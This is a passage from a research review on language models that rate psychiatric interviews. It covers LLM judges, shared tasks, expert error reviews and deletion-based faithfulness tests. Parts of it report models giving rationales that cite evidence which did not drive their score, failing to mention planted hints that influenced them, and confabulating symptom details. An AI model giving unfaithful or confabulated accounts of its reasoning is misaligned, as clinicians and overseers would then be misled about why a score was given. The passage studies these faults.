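The fourth stage does require judgement, so the figures depend on the judge. Zhang and colleagues used DeepSeek V4 Flash as the judge and took the majority of three verdicts on each claim. Two of the researchers labelled 70 claims without seeing those verdicts, and their labels matched the judge's verdicts on 91% and 89% of the claims. The two researchers agreed with each other about as often.

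In nearly all the disagreements, the judge was stricter than the researchers. Both researchers accepted all 30 claims that the judge had rated fully supported. Of the 30 it had rated partly supported, one researcher considered four fully supported and the other five. The judge's instructions to give less credit in unclear cases probably contributed to this. If the same proportion of Claude Opus 5's partly supported claims were fully supported, its share of fully supported claims would rise from 37.1% to roughly 45–47%.

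Using other judges changed the figures more. Among claims with a real quotation, DeepSeek V4 Flash rated 38% of Claude Opus 5's claims and 77% of GPT-5.4's as fully supported. With Grok 4.3 as the judge, the figures were 30% and 64%. GPT-5.4 scored much higher with both judges, so the comparison between models is more reliable than any single percentage.

A different judge would still miss omissions, such as the sister's visit in the invented interview, because it would be given only the question, the claim and the quotations. The test also favours models whose claims contain little information, such as "The client feels low", which is easy to support but almost useless for choosing between a rating of 2 and a rating of 6.

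Zhang and colleagues also point out that a supported claim can still be clinically wrong, for instance because the guideline is out of date. Similarly, if a client plays down her symptoms in an interview, quotations from it can support a rating that is wrong.

### Reasoning that goes further than the evidence

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MIRAMIND*, study a similar gap in mental-health text. They use the term "restraint failure" for a judgement stronger than the evidence allows, such as a specific diagnosis based on a remark about feeling upset. They tested 20 models on a benchmark that combines 13 datasets, including social media posts, counselling dialogues and psychiatry exam questions.

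The evaluation scores the reasoning as well as the final answer. GPT-5 mini splits each explanation into steps and labels how each step relates to the input or to earlier steps, for example as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. It also rates the whole explanation from 0 to 2 for logical coherence, avoidance of unnecessary steps, restraint in using clinical terms, and how much information the steps add. DeepSeek-R1 was among the most accurate models, but 4.1% of its steps were labelled contradictory, compared with 0.5% for Llama 4. It also used about eight steps per explanation, compared with five for Llama 4.

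These measures only indirectly test whether explanations avoid overstating the evidence. The coherence rating penalises unsupported leaps, but no step label marks a claim as stronger than the evidence. A step that turns "I've been a bit down" into "persistent low mood" could therefore count as supported. Xiao and colleagues also give an explanation zero if its final answer is wrong, so the main ratings partly measure accuracy. The judge was also less reliable on some ratings than on others, matching the human consensus on coherence in all 70 explanations checked but on economy of steps in only 69%.

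The score that Yuan, Tamo and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Evidence-Guided LLMs to Enhance Trustworthy Depression Diagnosis*, propose sounds closer to a check on quotations. Their prompt leads a model through a dialogue between patient and clinician in steps: extract the symptoms, match them to possible disorders, check the criteria and exclusions, then diagnose. A "knowledge attribution score" then rates the reasoning. Software breaks the reasoning into single claims and compares each with facts from the DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual, such as "major depressive disorder has the symptom depressed mood". A claim earns 2 points if the manual supports it, 1 if it extrapolates from the manual, 0 if the manual has nothing on it and −1 if it contradicts the manual. The software multiplies these points by a match score between 0 and 1, which reflects similar wording and shared medical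 terms, and adds up the results:

Attribution score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−S)), where S is the sum of points × match score over all claims

The score is based on a comparison with the manual and does not take the client's words into account. "Insomnia is a symptom of depression" scores well even if the client sleeps soundly. The score therefore does not measure source accuracy or support in the sense that a clinician reviewing an interview needs.

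Adding up the claims also means that one contradiction barely lowers the score when the manual supports several other claims. If every claim has a match score of 0.5, five supported claims give S = 5 and an attribution score of 0.993. Adding a sixth claim that contradicts the manual lowers the attribution score only to 0.989. Reasoning with no link to the manual still gets 0.5. The average in the study's own analysis was 0.94, so most explanations score near the top.

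Yuan and colleagues partly correct for this with a second score, which measures whether the reasoning follows the manual's rules on the number and type of symptoms. In one example, a model diagnosed major depression from four symptoms, none of them a core symptom. The attribution score was 0.58 and the logic score was 0, for a combined score of 0.29. A clinician would find the logic check useful, but it also doesn't test whether the extracted symptoms are correct.

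The step-by-step prompt raised accuracy over a direct request, for example from 79% to 88% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. However, this gain shows closer agreement with another model, GPT-4o-mini, which produced the reference diagnoses by applying the manual's criteria to symptoms that experts had marked.

### Competitions to find the evidence

Researchers have also tested whether models find the passages that experts would pick. Much of this work takes place in shared tasks, competitions in which teams work on the same data and the organisers score the results. In 2023, systems in one shared task at eRisk, a series on detecting risks in online text, ranked sentences by their relevance to depressive symptoms.

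*Overview of the CLPsych 2024 Shared Task* (Chim, Tsakalidis and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition on finding evidence for suicide risk, held by CLPsych, a workshop on language technology and clinical psychology. The systems received a person's Reddit posts with a risk level already assigned, and had to find passages that justified it. *Psychological Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024), an entry in that competition, describes prompts that told the model to justify the given level. Such a task measures how well a model can justify a rating, and a model may justify a wrong rating just as fluently.

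The 2025 edition dropped the assigned level. In Tseriotou, Chim and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the CLPsych 2025 Shared Task*, the systems had to mark passages that showed either "maladaptive" states, such as hopelessness, or "adaptive" ones, such as coping. Two master's students in clinical psychology had marked the reference passages, and the test set covered 94 posts by 10 people. The organisers measured recall as follows:

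Recall = the average, over all reference passages, of the highest similarity to any passage the system marked

The similarity measure compares meaning, so a near match earns partial credit. The organisers preferred recall because missing evidence is worse than including too much. The students had also marked only the most striking passage for each feature, so a system could be penalised unfairly for finding another good one. But a system can raise its recall by highlighting half the post, so a second version of the measure lowers the score when the highlighted text is longer than the reference.

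The best of the 14 teams, uOttawa, had a recall of 0.64, or 0.50 after the adjustment for length. Another team's recall fell from 0.60 to 0.34 after the same adjustment, so much of it came from marking too much text. The 0.64 is an average similarity and doesn't mean the system found 64% of the passages.

Systems found maladaptive passages more easily than adaptive ones, with best scores of 0.71 and 0.59 respectively. *A Baseline for Self-state Identification and Classification in Mental Health Data* (2025) suggests that this is because people often express despair in recognisable words, whereas crying or anger at a partner can be a healthy expression of feeling. If the same holds in interviews, models will be worse at finding the remarks that count against a high score, which are the ones a clinician most needs when the score is too high.

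These are the newest CLPsych results for finding passages, because the 2026 tasks did not include this. Ziaei Bideh, Job and colleagues (2026) explain in *CUNY at CLPsych 2026* that systems instead had to name the feelings, behaviours, thoughts and desires in each post and rate from 1 to 5 how strongly the adaptive and maladaptive states were present. Their system came first on naming, with an average F1 of only 0.442 across the categories. Models tended to mark too many features as present. One run of Gemma 3 marked 555 in posts where the annotators had marked 292. *psytechlab at CLPsych 2026* (2026) lists the winning error on the strength ratings as 0.917, close to a full point on the five-point scale, using a measure that gives large errors extra weight.

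Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The 3rd IEEE BigData Challenge Cup*, ask teams in a suicide-risk competition to assign each of a set of Reddit users one of four risk levels and to return the expressions behind the rating, along with risk factors and protective factors such as family support. Requiring protective factors is an improvement, because a system can't complete the task by collecting only alarming remarks. But the score for expressions counts shared words, so it can miss a change in meaning. If the reference is "I never feel like getting up" and the system returns "feel like getting up", all four returned words are correct and they cover four of the six in the reference. F1, as usually defined, is then 0.8, even though leaving out "never" reverses the meaning.

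### From guidelines and posts to an interview score

Guideline authors try to state the patient group, the dose and the strength of a recommendation explicitly, but clients don't talk that way. "I've been living on toast" may indicate poor appetite, low energy or lack of money. A judge that requires explicit support would reject the quotation as evidence for any of these, while a lenient judge would accept it for all three. In the guideline test, the lenient standard passed nearly every claim from the stronger models that had a real quotation, so it barely distinguished between those models.

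The questions in that test were also designed to have answers in the source. Many item scores depend on something being absent. A 0 for suicidal thoughts may be based only on the word "no". If nobody asked about them, there is nothing to quote, and the correct output is "cannot be scored".

The largest difference is that a rating also requires a step from the claim to a score. As in the "rock bottom" example, quotations can show that a client has a symptom without establishing its score, which on the PHQ-8 depends on the number of days the client had it. For the work and activities item on the Hamilton depression scale, the rater needs to know how much the client has stopped doing. To test whether quotations support a score, the judge would need the scale's anchors and would have to treat the score as a claim made up of several points. For a 4 on Reported Sadness, these include that the low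 mood occurred within the past week, was pervasive and was still affected by events.

Labeling each part of an item separately would help a clinician more than giving the whole item one label. For example, a test could mark "low mood" as stated, "pervasive" as inferred and "past week" as missing, so she would know what to look up or ask. None of these studies tested whether separate labels help, and none measured how often a client's quoted words justify an item score. Evidence on how often they do has to come from people who read the interviews.

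## Expert reviews of ratings and rationales from interviews

In an expert review, a trained person checks the model's output against the interview and works out why any wrong scores are wrong. This is slow, but it can catch errors that take clinical judgement to see. The reviewers in these studies had the transcript and knew they were looking for errors. Their counts show the number and kinds of errors there are to find, but not how many a clinician would notice when short of time.

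Most of the evidence comes from three studies published between July and September 2026. They cover young people at risk of psychosis, cancer patients in South Korea and a simulated patient in Germany.

### Summaries of psychosis-risk interviews

Some young people have mild or occasional psychotic experiences, such as hearing a voice now and then, without having a psychotic illness. Specialist services interview them to judge whether they are at high risk of developing one. In *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk*, Zhu, Tashevski and colleagues (2026) tested whether 11 openly available models could score these interviews. They had 678 partial transcripts from 373 participants in an international research project. About 78% of the participants were in the high-risk group, and the rest were healthy volunteers.

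The interview, called the PSYCHS, covers 15 types of symptom, including suspiciousness, grandiosity and hearing things. The rater scores each for severity and frequency from 0 to 6. The project had transcribed only the first 30 minutes of each interview, and the researchers divided these transcripts by hand into about 4,700 sections, one per symptom. Llama 3.3 70B did best overall, with an ICC of 0.74 for severity and 0.75 for frequency against the human ratings. Its scores flagged 93% of the visits at which the participant met the risk criteria, but also 42% of the visits at which the participant did not. Like the other models, it tended to score too high when the human rating was low.

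With each pair of scores, the model had to write a summary of three to five sentences that quoted or paraphrased the evidence. Two of the researchers, both experienced in these interviews, compared 10% of Llama's summaries (about 470) with the transcripts. They judged that 93.3% fully represented what the participant had said, 5.6% had minor inaccuracies and 1.0% had moderate ones. Omissions were rare. In 0.8% of the summaries, the model left out something moderately important, such as drug use around the time the symptoms began, but it never left out a safety concern.

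In 2.7% of the summaries, the reviewers found a confabulation that affected the scoring. Usually the model had written that an experience was distressing or disrupted daily life when the participant had reported neither. Both phrases come from the scoring guidance in the prompt, so the model had apparently copied the criteria into the evidence. Similarly, when Zhu and colleagues added example cases from another interview manual to the prompt, some models attributed symptoms from the examples to the participant.

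Such errors are rare, but they matter because details about distress and disruption justify a higher score. A full interview produces 15 summaries, so a rate of 2.7% would put at least one of these confabulations in about a third of interviews if they occurred at random. The reviewers counted only confabulations that affected scoring, so the total may be higher. Because the prompt allowed paraphrase, software can't detect confabulations by searching the transcript for matching words. Requiring a verbatim quotation for every mention of distress would make that check possible.

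The 93.3% figure measures source accuracy, not whether the evidence supports the label. *AnchorSIPS* (2026) describes a review that was aimed more directly at that question. Three reviewers trained in psychosis-risk interviewing used six criteria to judge whether the evidence matched the label. The review covered only 15 records, from synthetic interviews.

Even a modest expert review is better than the usual practice of researchers giving their own impression. Chen, Horga and Escola (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity in Patients At Risk*, used OpenAI's o3-mini to score interviews from the same project on a general 24-item psychiatric scale. The model generated an explanation for every score. The researchers called the explanations "sensible" but reported no expert check. For structured interviews, the model's average total was close to the human raters' (36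 against 38). For open conversations, its totals were about ten points too low, probably because nobody had asked about many of the symptoms.

### Scoring from the summary alone

The two experts in the psychosis-risk study also scored the symptoms from the summaries alone, without seeing the model's scores or the original human ratings. The table shows how strongly the three sets of scores correlated.

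| Comparison | Severity | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Experts reading summaries, and the model | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Experts reading summaries, and the original ratings | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| The model, and the original ratings | 0.82 | 0.80 |

The experts' ratings closely matched the model's, but the experts were reading the model's own summary of the interview. Their agreement shows that the summary fits the score, but it can't show that either fits the interview. Suppose a participant says that classmates bullied her and that she now keeps away from them. The model gives suspiciousness a 4 and writes that her mistrust is persistent, distressing and disruptive. An expert who reads only that summary will probably give a 4 too, even if the participant never said she was distressed.

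The required format puts the scores before the justification, as in LlaMADRS, which makes such a fit more likely. The correlation also would not reflect a constant gap between the experts' scores and the model's, which matters because this model's main weakness was scoring too high.

The second row is more informative, because the original raters had conducted the interviews and never saw the summaries. The experts' scores were slightly closer to the original raters' scores than the model's were. Some summaries may have contained enough evidence for a clinician to correct the model's score. But the differences are small (0.86 against 0.82 for severity), and the experts were specialists who scored carefully and had no reason to hurry.

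### The fifteen largest disagreements

Zhu and colleagues also looked for cases where the models' scores were furthest from the human ratings. They ranked every section by the average gap across all 11 models and by the gap for the best models, and the two experts reviewed the top 15.

In eight of them, the models had treated an ordinary experience as a symptom, such as mistrust after a particular bad experience like bullying. In four, the participant had mentioned a different symptom during that part of the interview, and the models counted it towards the wrong score. In one, they had misunderstood a situation, such as a person using gestures to communicate. In the remaining two, the experts thought that the models had scored the transcript correctly and that the original rater had probably known something that was not in it.

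The eight ordinary experiences are the hardest to check with a quotation. The participant did say that she mistrusted people, and the remark does concern suspiciousness, but the clinician also has to know that she had good reason. The reviewers found that the summaries sometimes left out this kind of context, including participants' explanations that an experience was within the normal range.

Because the fifteen cases were chosen for being extreme, they can't show how common each error is in ordinary cases. The ranking also gave weight to very small models, including one with only a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), whose mistakes a clinic would probably never see. The sample was also easier than a clinic's, because healthy volunteers and people at high risk are fairly distinct groups. A clinic also sees people with trauma, autism or severe anxiety, whose experiences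 are easier to mistake for early psychosis.

### When the experts side with the model

The two cases in which the model's score fitted the transcript show that a disagreement is not always the model's error. *DepressLLM* (2025) reports a similar review of a model that detects depression in personal narratives. Two psychiatrists examined 16 cases in which the model was at least 95% confident but disagreed with the person's own PHQ-9 questionnaire. Both sided with the model in 12 cases, and they split on the other four. However, they knew the model's answer and had commented on its reasoning, which may have swayed them. They made familiar criticisms of the explanations: too little attention to the timing of events and to protective factors, and difficulty telling a normal emotional reaction from an abnormal one.

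Experts can also agree with a rationale because they share its conclusion. In *MLlm-DR* (2025), clinical experts rated the rationales behind a model's depression scores on two sets of interviews, and gave the top mark to 77% in the first set and 64% in the second. The top mark meant that the expert would have made the same assessment, so it is a poor measure of whether the quoted evidence was accurate or complete. On the second set, the experts' own scores were slightly further from the reference ratings than the model's were.

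### Symptom ratings from cancer patients' interviews

*Large Language Models for Distress Rating in Korean Psycho-Oncology Interviews* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of errors on individual items. Three psychiatrists who specialise in cancer care interviewed 101 patients, 88 of them women and 70 with breast cancer. During the interviews, the psychiatrists rated 39 items from 0 to 3, covering psychiatric and physical symptoms and how much these interfered with daily life. A score of 2 or more meant the symptom was clinically significant. An app recorded the time of each rating, which linked the rating to a passage of the conversation.

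GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash then scored the corrected Korean transcripts and gave a brief rationale for each item. They received the whole interview and the passage the psychiatrist had tagged for each item. This made the task easier than in ordinary use, where the software has to find the passage itself.

Across 3,931 item ratings, the ICC with the psychiatrists was 0.872 for GPT-4o, 0.838 for Claude and 0.816 for Gemini. A second psychiatrist who rescored 30 of the interviews reached an ICC of 0.911 with the original ratings. GPT-4o matched the psychiatrists' exact score on 84% of items, but a program that always answered 0 would have matched it on 54%.

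The researchers then examined every case in which either the model or the psychiatrist gave a score of 1 or lower and the other gave 2 or higher. There were 248 such cases for GPT-4o, 301 for Claude and 355 for Gemini, or between two and four per patient. One psychiatrist, who was not told which model was involved, read the transcript, both scores and the rationale for each, then decided whether the model had clearly erred or the evidence was ambiguous.

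Many of the mismatches were ambiguous (39% for GPT-4o, 29% for Claude and 33% for Gemini). GPT-4o had 97 ambiguous mismatches, compared with 88 for Claude and 118 for Gemini. Its share was the highest because it made fewer clear errors, so the percentage doesn't mean that it coped worse with unclear speech. In ambiguous cases, rereading the quotation won't show which score is right.

A second reviewer checked 150 of these decisions and mostly agreed about which were ambiguous (a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The categories covered ambiguous mismatches and model scores that were too high or too low, but not mistakes by the psychiatrist. Given how often reviewers elsewhere sided with the model, some of the "clear" errors may be the psychiatrist's. The review also skipped the items on which the model and psychiatrist agreed, so it didn't measure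 how often a right score came with a bad rationale.

### Right evidence, wrong threshold

The table sorts the clear errors by cause, adding together scores that were too high and too low.

| Cause of the error | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misapplied the criteria for severity | 76 | 89 | 94 |
| Misjudged an indirect emotional cue | 32 | 69 | 88 |
| Used evidence about another symptom | 16 | 15 | 7 |
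| Assigned the remark to the wrong concept | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Confused physical and psychiatric symptoms | 7 | 11 | 12 |
| Misunderstood what the patient said | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| Confused personality with a symptom | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Used the wrong time period | 3 | 7 | 13 |
| All clear errors | 151 | 213 | 237 |

Misapplied criteria account for 40% to 50% of each model's clear errors. In these cases, the model identified the right remark and interpreted it correctly, but misjudged whether the symptom was frequent, lasting or disruptive enough to count as significant. Claude and Gemini mostly rated too high, while GPT-4o rated too high and too low about equally often. Vail and colleagues found a related pattern on the Hamilton depression scale, where all five of their models tended to score the insomnia and anxiety items too high.

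As with the "rock bottom" remark, the quotation can be real and relevant without being enough to determine the correct score. To catch the error, the clinician has to redo the rating after already seeing the model's answer. Misunderstood words are the easiest errors to spot from the quotation, but they account for only 3% to 4% of all errors.

Errors on indirect cues, by contrast, were mostly scores that were too low. Gemini overlooked or underrated such cues 71 times and overread them 17 times. The prompt may have contributed by telling the models to score lower when evidence was unclear. A clinician who reviews only the high scores would not catch the ones that were too low.

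Some errors are specific to cancer care. Chemotherapy can cause fatigue, poor appetite and bad sleep, which are also symptoms of depression, and all the errors in this category were scores that were too high. Each model made 7 to 12 such errors, fewer than one might expect in this group.

Kim and colleagues disclose that one of the researchers co-founded the company Genesis Lab, another works there and a third is a non-executive director. The company gave the study no money or materials.

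### More citations, but not smaller errors

Kim and colleagues also examined whether rationales that look better accompany more accurate scores. Three newer models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Pro 3.1, rated every rationale from 1 to 5 on four qualities, and the researchers averaged their ratings. They then tested how each quality related to the size of scoring errors, allowing for differences between patients, items and symptom groups.

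| Quality of the rationale | What a high rating means | Relation to the scoring error |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | It refers to specific evidence | Larger error for GPT-4o and Claude; no such link for Gemini |
| Structure | It sets out evidence, interpretation and score | Larger error for all three |
| Mapping | The score follows from the interpretation | Smaller error for all three |
| Expansion | It goes beyond what the patient said | Larger error for all three |

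The comparison between models also suggests that clinicians could choose a less accurate model if they took plentiful citations as a sign of accuracy. Claude had the highest average rating for citation (4.7) and GPT-4o the lowest (4.3), but GPT-4o agreed best with the psychiatrists.

The model may both write fuller justifications and make more mistakes when cases are difficult, so these results don't show that citing evidence makes scores worse. If a patient says she has no trouble with her appetite, the model can write one line and is almost certain to be right, but if she describes good days and bad days, it has more to cite and interpret, and more chances to be wrong. The analysis allowed for patients and items that are harder on average, but not for one patient's muddled answer about one symptom. Kim and colleagues accept that this could explain the result for expansion, and it could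 equally explain the results for citation and structure.

*Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) partly tests this explanation. The researchers gave 95 models 87 tasks based on health records, case reports and online consultations. Each model answered every question twice, once directly and once after reasoning step by step, and 82 of the 95 did worse with reasoning. For four models, the researchers also sorted the cases into ten groups by the length of the reasoning and compared the two answers on the same cases.

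The direct answers were also less accurate on the cases that had drawn long reasoning, so hard cases produce longer text. But the extra accuracy lost with reasoning also grew with length, from roughly 5 to 15 percentage points for GPT-4o. Difficulty therefore explains part of the pattern, but apparently not all of it. However, reasoning may do the most harm on hard cases, in which case length would still be only a marker of difficulty.

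The result applies only loosely to the Korean rationales, because Wu and colleagues measured the length of reasoning that came before an answer, while Kim and colleagues rated the content of short justifications. Wu and colleagues also found that models did better when their reasoning mentioned more of the medical concepts in the source text, which counts against any general rule that more evidence means more error. A direct test would have the same model score the same interviews with and without being required to quote them.

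Using AI models as judges adds further uncertainty. The judges came from the same three companies as the models they rated, although the researchers removed the names. Psychiatrists also rated the rationales for ten patients, and their agreement with the AI judges ranged from an ICC of 0.65 to 0.82. Agreement was only moderate for citation and structure, the two qualities with the most surprising results. When the psychiatrists' ratings replaced the AI ratings, all four relations kept the same direction, but not all were statistically significant in such a small sample.

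The finding on mapping is the most useful to a clinician because she can check whether a score matches its rationale without opening the transcript. If the rationale describes occasional worry that doesn't interfere with anything and the score is a 2, there is an error. This check catches only contradictions between the two, so it misses cases where the model misjudges the severity and writes a rationale to match. Good mapping also doesn't establish faithfulness.

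### A model and 108 clinicians rate the same patient

In *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues (2026) compared models with clinicians, the people who would be reviewing the models' ratings. They used the AMDP system, a list of 100 psychiatric symptoms that is widely used in German-speaking countries. A trained simulated patient portrayed depression, mania and schizophrenia without a script in three interviews of about half an hour each. Raters marked each symptom as "absent", "present" or "not assessable". Three senior psychiatrists agreed on the reference ratings, which took them about three hours per interview.

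The 108 clinicians came from three German hospitals, and 71% were doctors training in psychiatry. They watched the videos, while ten models read the transcripts. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro did best among the models, matching the reference on 72% of the symptoms. Clinicians averaged 68%, with individual scores from 36% to 89%. The researchers chose GPT-5.1 for the main comparison. After correcting for multiple tests, they found no significant difference between it and the average clinician in any of the three interviews. They had picked the best of ten models in several configurations, so the 72% somewhat overstates GPT-5.1's accuracy.

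The clinicians did better as a group. Their majority rating was wrong in 69 of 300 cases, and GPT-5.1's rating was wrong in 84. In 44 of their 69 errors, the clinicians rated a symptom present or absent when the interview gave too little information to tell. GPT-5.1 made this error less often, but in 28 cases it rated a symptom "not assessable" when the experts considered it absent.

Some of this caution is reasonable, because the model can't see the patient. Nine of the symptoms, such as restlessness and blunted emotional expression, depend on observation, and GPT-5.1 called them "not assessable" in 17 of 27 cases. In the schizophrenia interview, it got all nine wrong. But it also used "not assessable" more often than the clinicians did for symptoms that a transcript can show (19% against 11%). A reviewer can deal with a "not assessable" rating more easily than with a confident guess, provided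 she has time to fill the gap.

Misapplied criteria caused many of the errors in the Korean study, but evidence that giving the model better definitions would help is mixed. When Lenz and colleagues added the AMDP definitions to the prompt, accuracy rose by two percentage points for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro but fell on average across the ten models, from 63% to 61%. Kim and colleagues tried separate descriptions for each symptom in a pilot, but returned to one general set of criteria because the models applied it more consistently.

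Newer versions have since replaced the leading models in all three studies. Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were already old when the results appeared, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, which Lenz and colleagues selected in November 2025, now have successors. Zhu and colleagues tested no commercial models because they kept the sensitive interviews on their own computers. They also left out models that reason at length before answering. Current models may well make fewer errors of judgement, so these error rates are out of date as estimates of what a clinician would face today.

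### Settling disagreements without reading a rationale

Because the clinicians and GPT-5.1 made different errors, Lenz and colleagues simulated using the model's ratings to settle disagreements between clinicians. They formed 2,091 pairs of clinicians who had rated the same interview. The pairs disagreed on 35.5% of the ratings. The simulation settled each disagreement by picking one of the two ratings at random, using the rating of a board-certified clinician who had seen the same video, or using GPT-5.1's rating. The table shows how often each method matched the reference on the disputed symptoms.

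| Interview | Random choice | Board-certified clinician | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 42% | 63% | 69% |
| Mania | 46% | 68% | 71% |
| Schizophrenia | 41% | 59% | 52% |

Choosing at random between two clinicians' ratings is a weak baseline. When the ratings differ, at most one can be right, so random choice can't average more than 50%. The 42% for depression implies that one of the two clinicians was right in about 84% of the disagreements. If they had discussed those cases and usually recognised the better argument, they might have beaten the model. The board-certified clinicians are a fairer comparison, but there were only nine for depression, eight for mania and three for schizophrenia.

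In this simulation, GPT-5.1's rating replaced the clinicians' ratings whenever two clinicians disagreed. GPT-5.1 had written a rationale for every rating, but no clinician read one. This amounts to clinicians accepting all the model's advice on disputed symptoms, both correct and wrong (an RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0). Real clinicians would reject some of each. Someone who had watched the patient pace the room would overrule a model that rated restlessness "not assessable", and someone else might reject a correct rating because the rationale was clumsy. Because the model's rating was used only for disagreements, it also could not correct errors both clinicians made, including their habit of rating symptoms on too little information.

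## Tests of whether an explanation reflects what produced the score

In the invented interview, the model's rationale cites lines 41 and 44, which justify a 4 on Reported Sadness, but the model based its 4 on the hospital stay. The rationale is unsound because it cites lines that did not influence the score, and incomplete because it omits the one that did. Luo (2026) uses these terms for the two faults in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*.

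Asking for the evidence before the score doesn't rule out such faults, because the model may already favour a score when it picks the lines. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) put hints in questions and tried to predict whether a model would use them, based on its internal activity before it wrote any reasoning. According to *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), these predictions were as good as those of another model that read all the reasoning.

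A clinician needs a faithful explanation to predict which clients the model will score wrongly, but not to check a single score. If a past hospital stay adds two points to the score, for example, she should recheck every client who has had one.

### Deleting the quotations, or keeping nothing else

To find out what a score depends on, someone has to change the interview and score it again. The usual measures come from ERASER, a 2020 benchmark for models that sort texts into categories:

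Comprehensiveness = p(whole text) − p(text without the quotations)

Sufficiency = p(whole text) − p(quotations alone)

Here p is the probability that the model gives to its original answer. If the model based its answer on the quotations, comprehensiveness is high because deleting them lowers p substantially, and sufficiency is close to 0 because p barely changes when the model sees only the quotations. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a lower value is better.

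These formulas treat all other answers alike. On an item scored from 0 to 6, a drop from 4 to 3 is minor and a drop from 4 to 0 is not, but the probability of a 4 may fall equally in both cases. A version for item scores can use the model's average score over repeated runs, S, instead:

Item comprehensiveness = |S(whole interview) − S(interview without the quotations)|

Item sufficiency = |S(whole interview) − S(quotations alone)|

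Both results are in points on the item's scale. The formulas use the absolute change because deleting the evidence for a low score should raise that score. As a control, the developer also needs to delete other client lines of similar length, since any cut can shift a score a little.

The table applies this to two invented models that both gave the client a 4 and quoted lines 41 and 44. The numbers are averages over ten runs.

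| Text that the model reads | Model that uses the quoted lines | Model that uses the hospital stay |
|---|---|---|
| Whole interview | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Lines 41 and 44 deleted | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| Lines 41 and 44 alone | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| Two other client lines deleted | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Line 60 (hospital stay) deleted | 4.0 | 2.1 |

A clinician would see the same score and quotations from both models, but only one model uses the quoted lines. Deleting those lines changes its score by 2.5 points (comprehensiveness), and keeping only those lines changes it by 0.2 (sufficiency). For the other model, deleting the quoted lines changes the score by 0.2, barely more than the 0.1 from deleting unrelated lines, and keeping only the quoted lines changes it by 1.8.

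The test in the last row of the table works only if someone already suspects that the hospital stay affected the score. A developer with no particular suspicion would have to delete each passage in turn. Even the five versions in the table, run ten times for each of the ten MADRS items, take 500 requests per interview. A developer could do that for a sample of interviews before release, but hardly for every client.

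### Why the score may not move

A score can stay the same after deletion even if the quotations contributed to it, because clients repeat themselves. If this client also says early on that every morning has been grim, deleting line 41 leaves much of the same evidence in place. If lines 41 and 44 still produce a 4 in the quotations-only test, they could have produced the original score, and repetition is a likely reason why deleting them changed nothing. Deleting every passage with the same content at once is a stricter check.

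Even then, the interviewer's side of the conversation may reveal the answer, for example through a follow-up question about how long the low mood has lasted. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, had 11 openly available models rate depression from the interviewer's words alone. When comparing a person above the questionnaire's depression cut-off with one below it, a typical model gave the first person the higher rating 59% of the time. This is a weak effect, since guessing would give 50%.

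A score can also change for the wrong reason. If the developer deletes an answer but leaves the question, the model may score the missing answer as a denial. Quotations without the surrounding text may lack the time period that the item requires. If the developer deletes the "no" that supports a 0 for suicidal thoughts, the model should return "cannot be scored" rather than a different number.

### Adding a detail that should not matter

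Deleting the quoted lines can show that they were irrelevant, but it doesn't directly reveal what the rationale left out. To find omissions, a tester adds or changes a detail that should have no effect, such as the client's eye colour, and scores the interview again. If the score changes by more than it does between ordinary reruns, a faithful new rationale would mention the detail.

In *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026) added irrelevant details to 50 synthetic psychiatric profiles and had four models estimate each person's risk of hospitalisation. Each profile had 15 relevant features, to which the researchers added up to 50 irrelevant ones, such as eye colour, pets and recycling habits, five at a time. As they added more, GPT-4o mini's estimates moved further from the original under all four wordings of the prompt, while those of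 Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did not. The researchers measured instability only in the risk score, so their results don't show whether an explanation would have mentioned the influence of the added details.

Demographic details have a similar effect on answers to medical questions. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), adding them to otherwise unchanged clinical vignettes altered 1,097 of 5,400 answers, or 20.3%. Some of these changes may be reasonable, because age or sex can matter to a diagnosis. The details also changed some explanations without changing the answer, so comparing scores alone would miss part of their influence.

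The most direct evidence on whether models' explanations disclose such influences comes from outside medicine. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that models often justified stereotyped answers without mentioning the feature behind the stereotype, as *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) planted hints in questions given to models that reason at length before they answer. The models rarely mentioned the hints that had influenced them, according to *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*. However, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that these tests are losing their value because planted cues change newer models' answers less often, and a cue that doesn't change the answer leaves no influence for the explanation to disclose.

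Some influences on a score come from outside the interview. Lin built 880 automated raters by combining the 11 models with different prompts and scoring methods, and applied them to 189 interviews. In some versions the models answered with letters. When Lin reversed the letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", the share of people flagged as depressed changed by a median of 21 percentage points, and by as much as 85. Quotations could not reveal this effect, because the interviews were the same both times. The choice of model explained 30% of the variation in total scores, while stable differences between participants explained only 10.5%.

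### What rationales in mental health disclose

Very few studies have tested faithfulness on real clinical interviews. The closest mental-health studies analyse the rationales or compare them across models, but none deleted the quoted passages from a real interview and scored it again. Some use "faithfulness" to mean source accuracy. For the faithfulness analysis in *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation* (2026), for example, three graduate students checked 359 claims against what patients had said.

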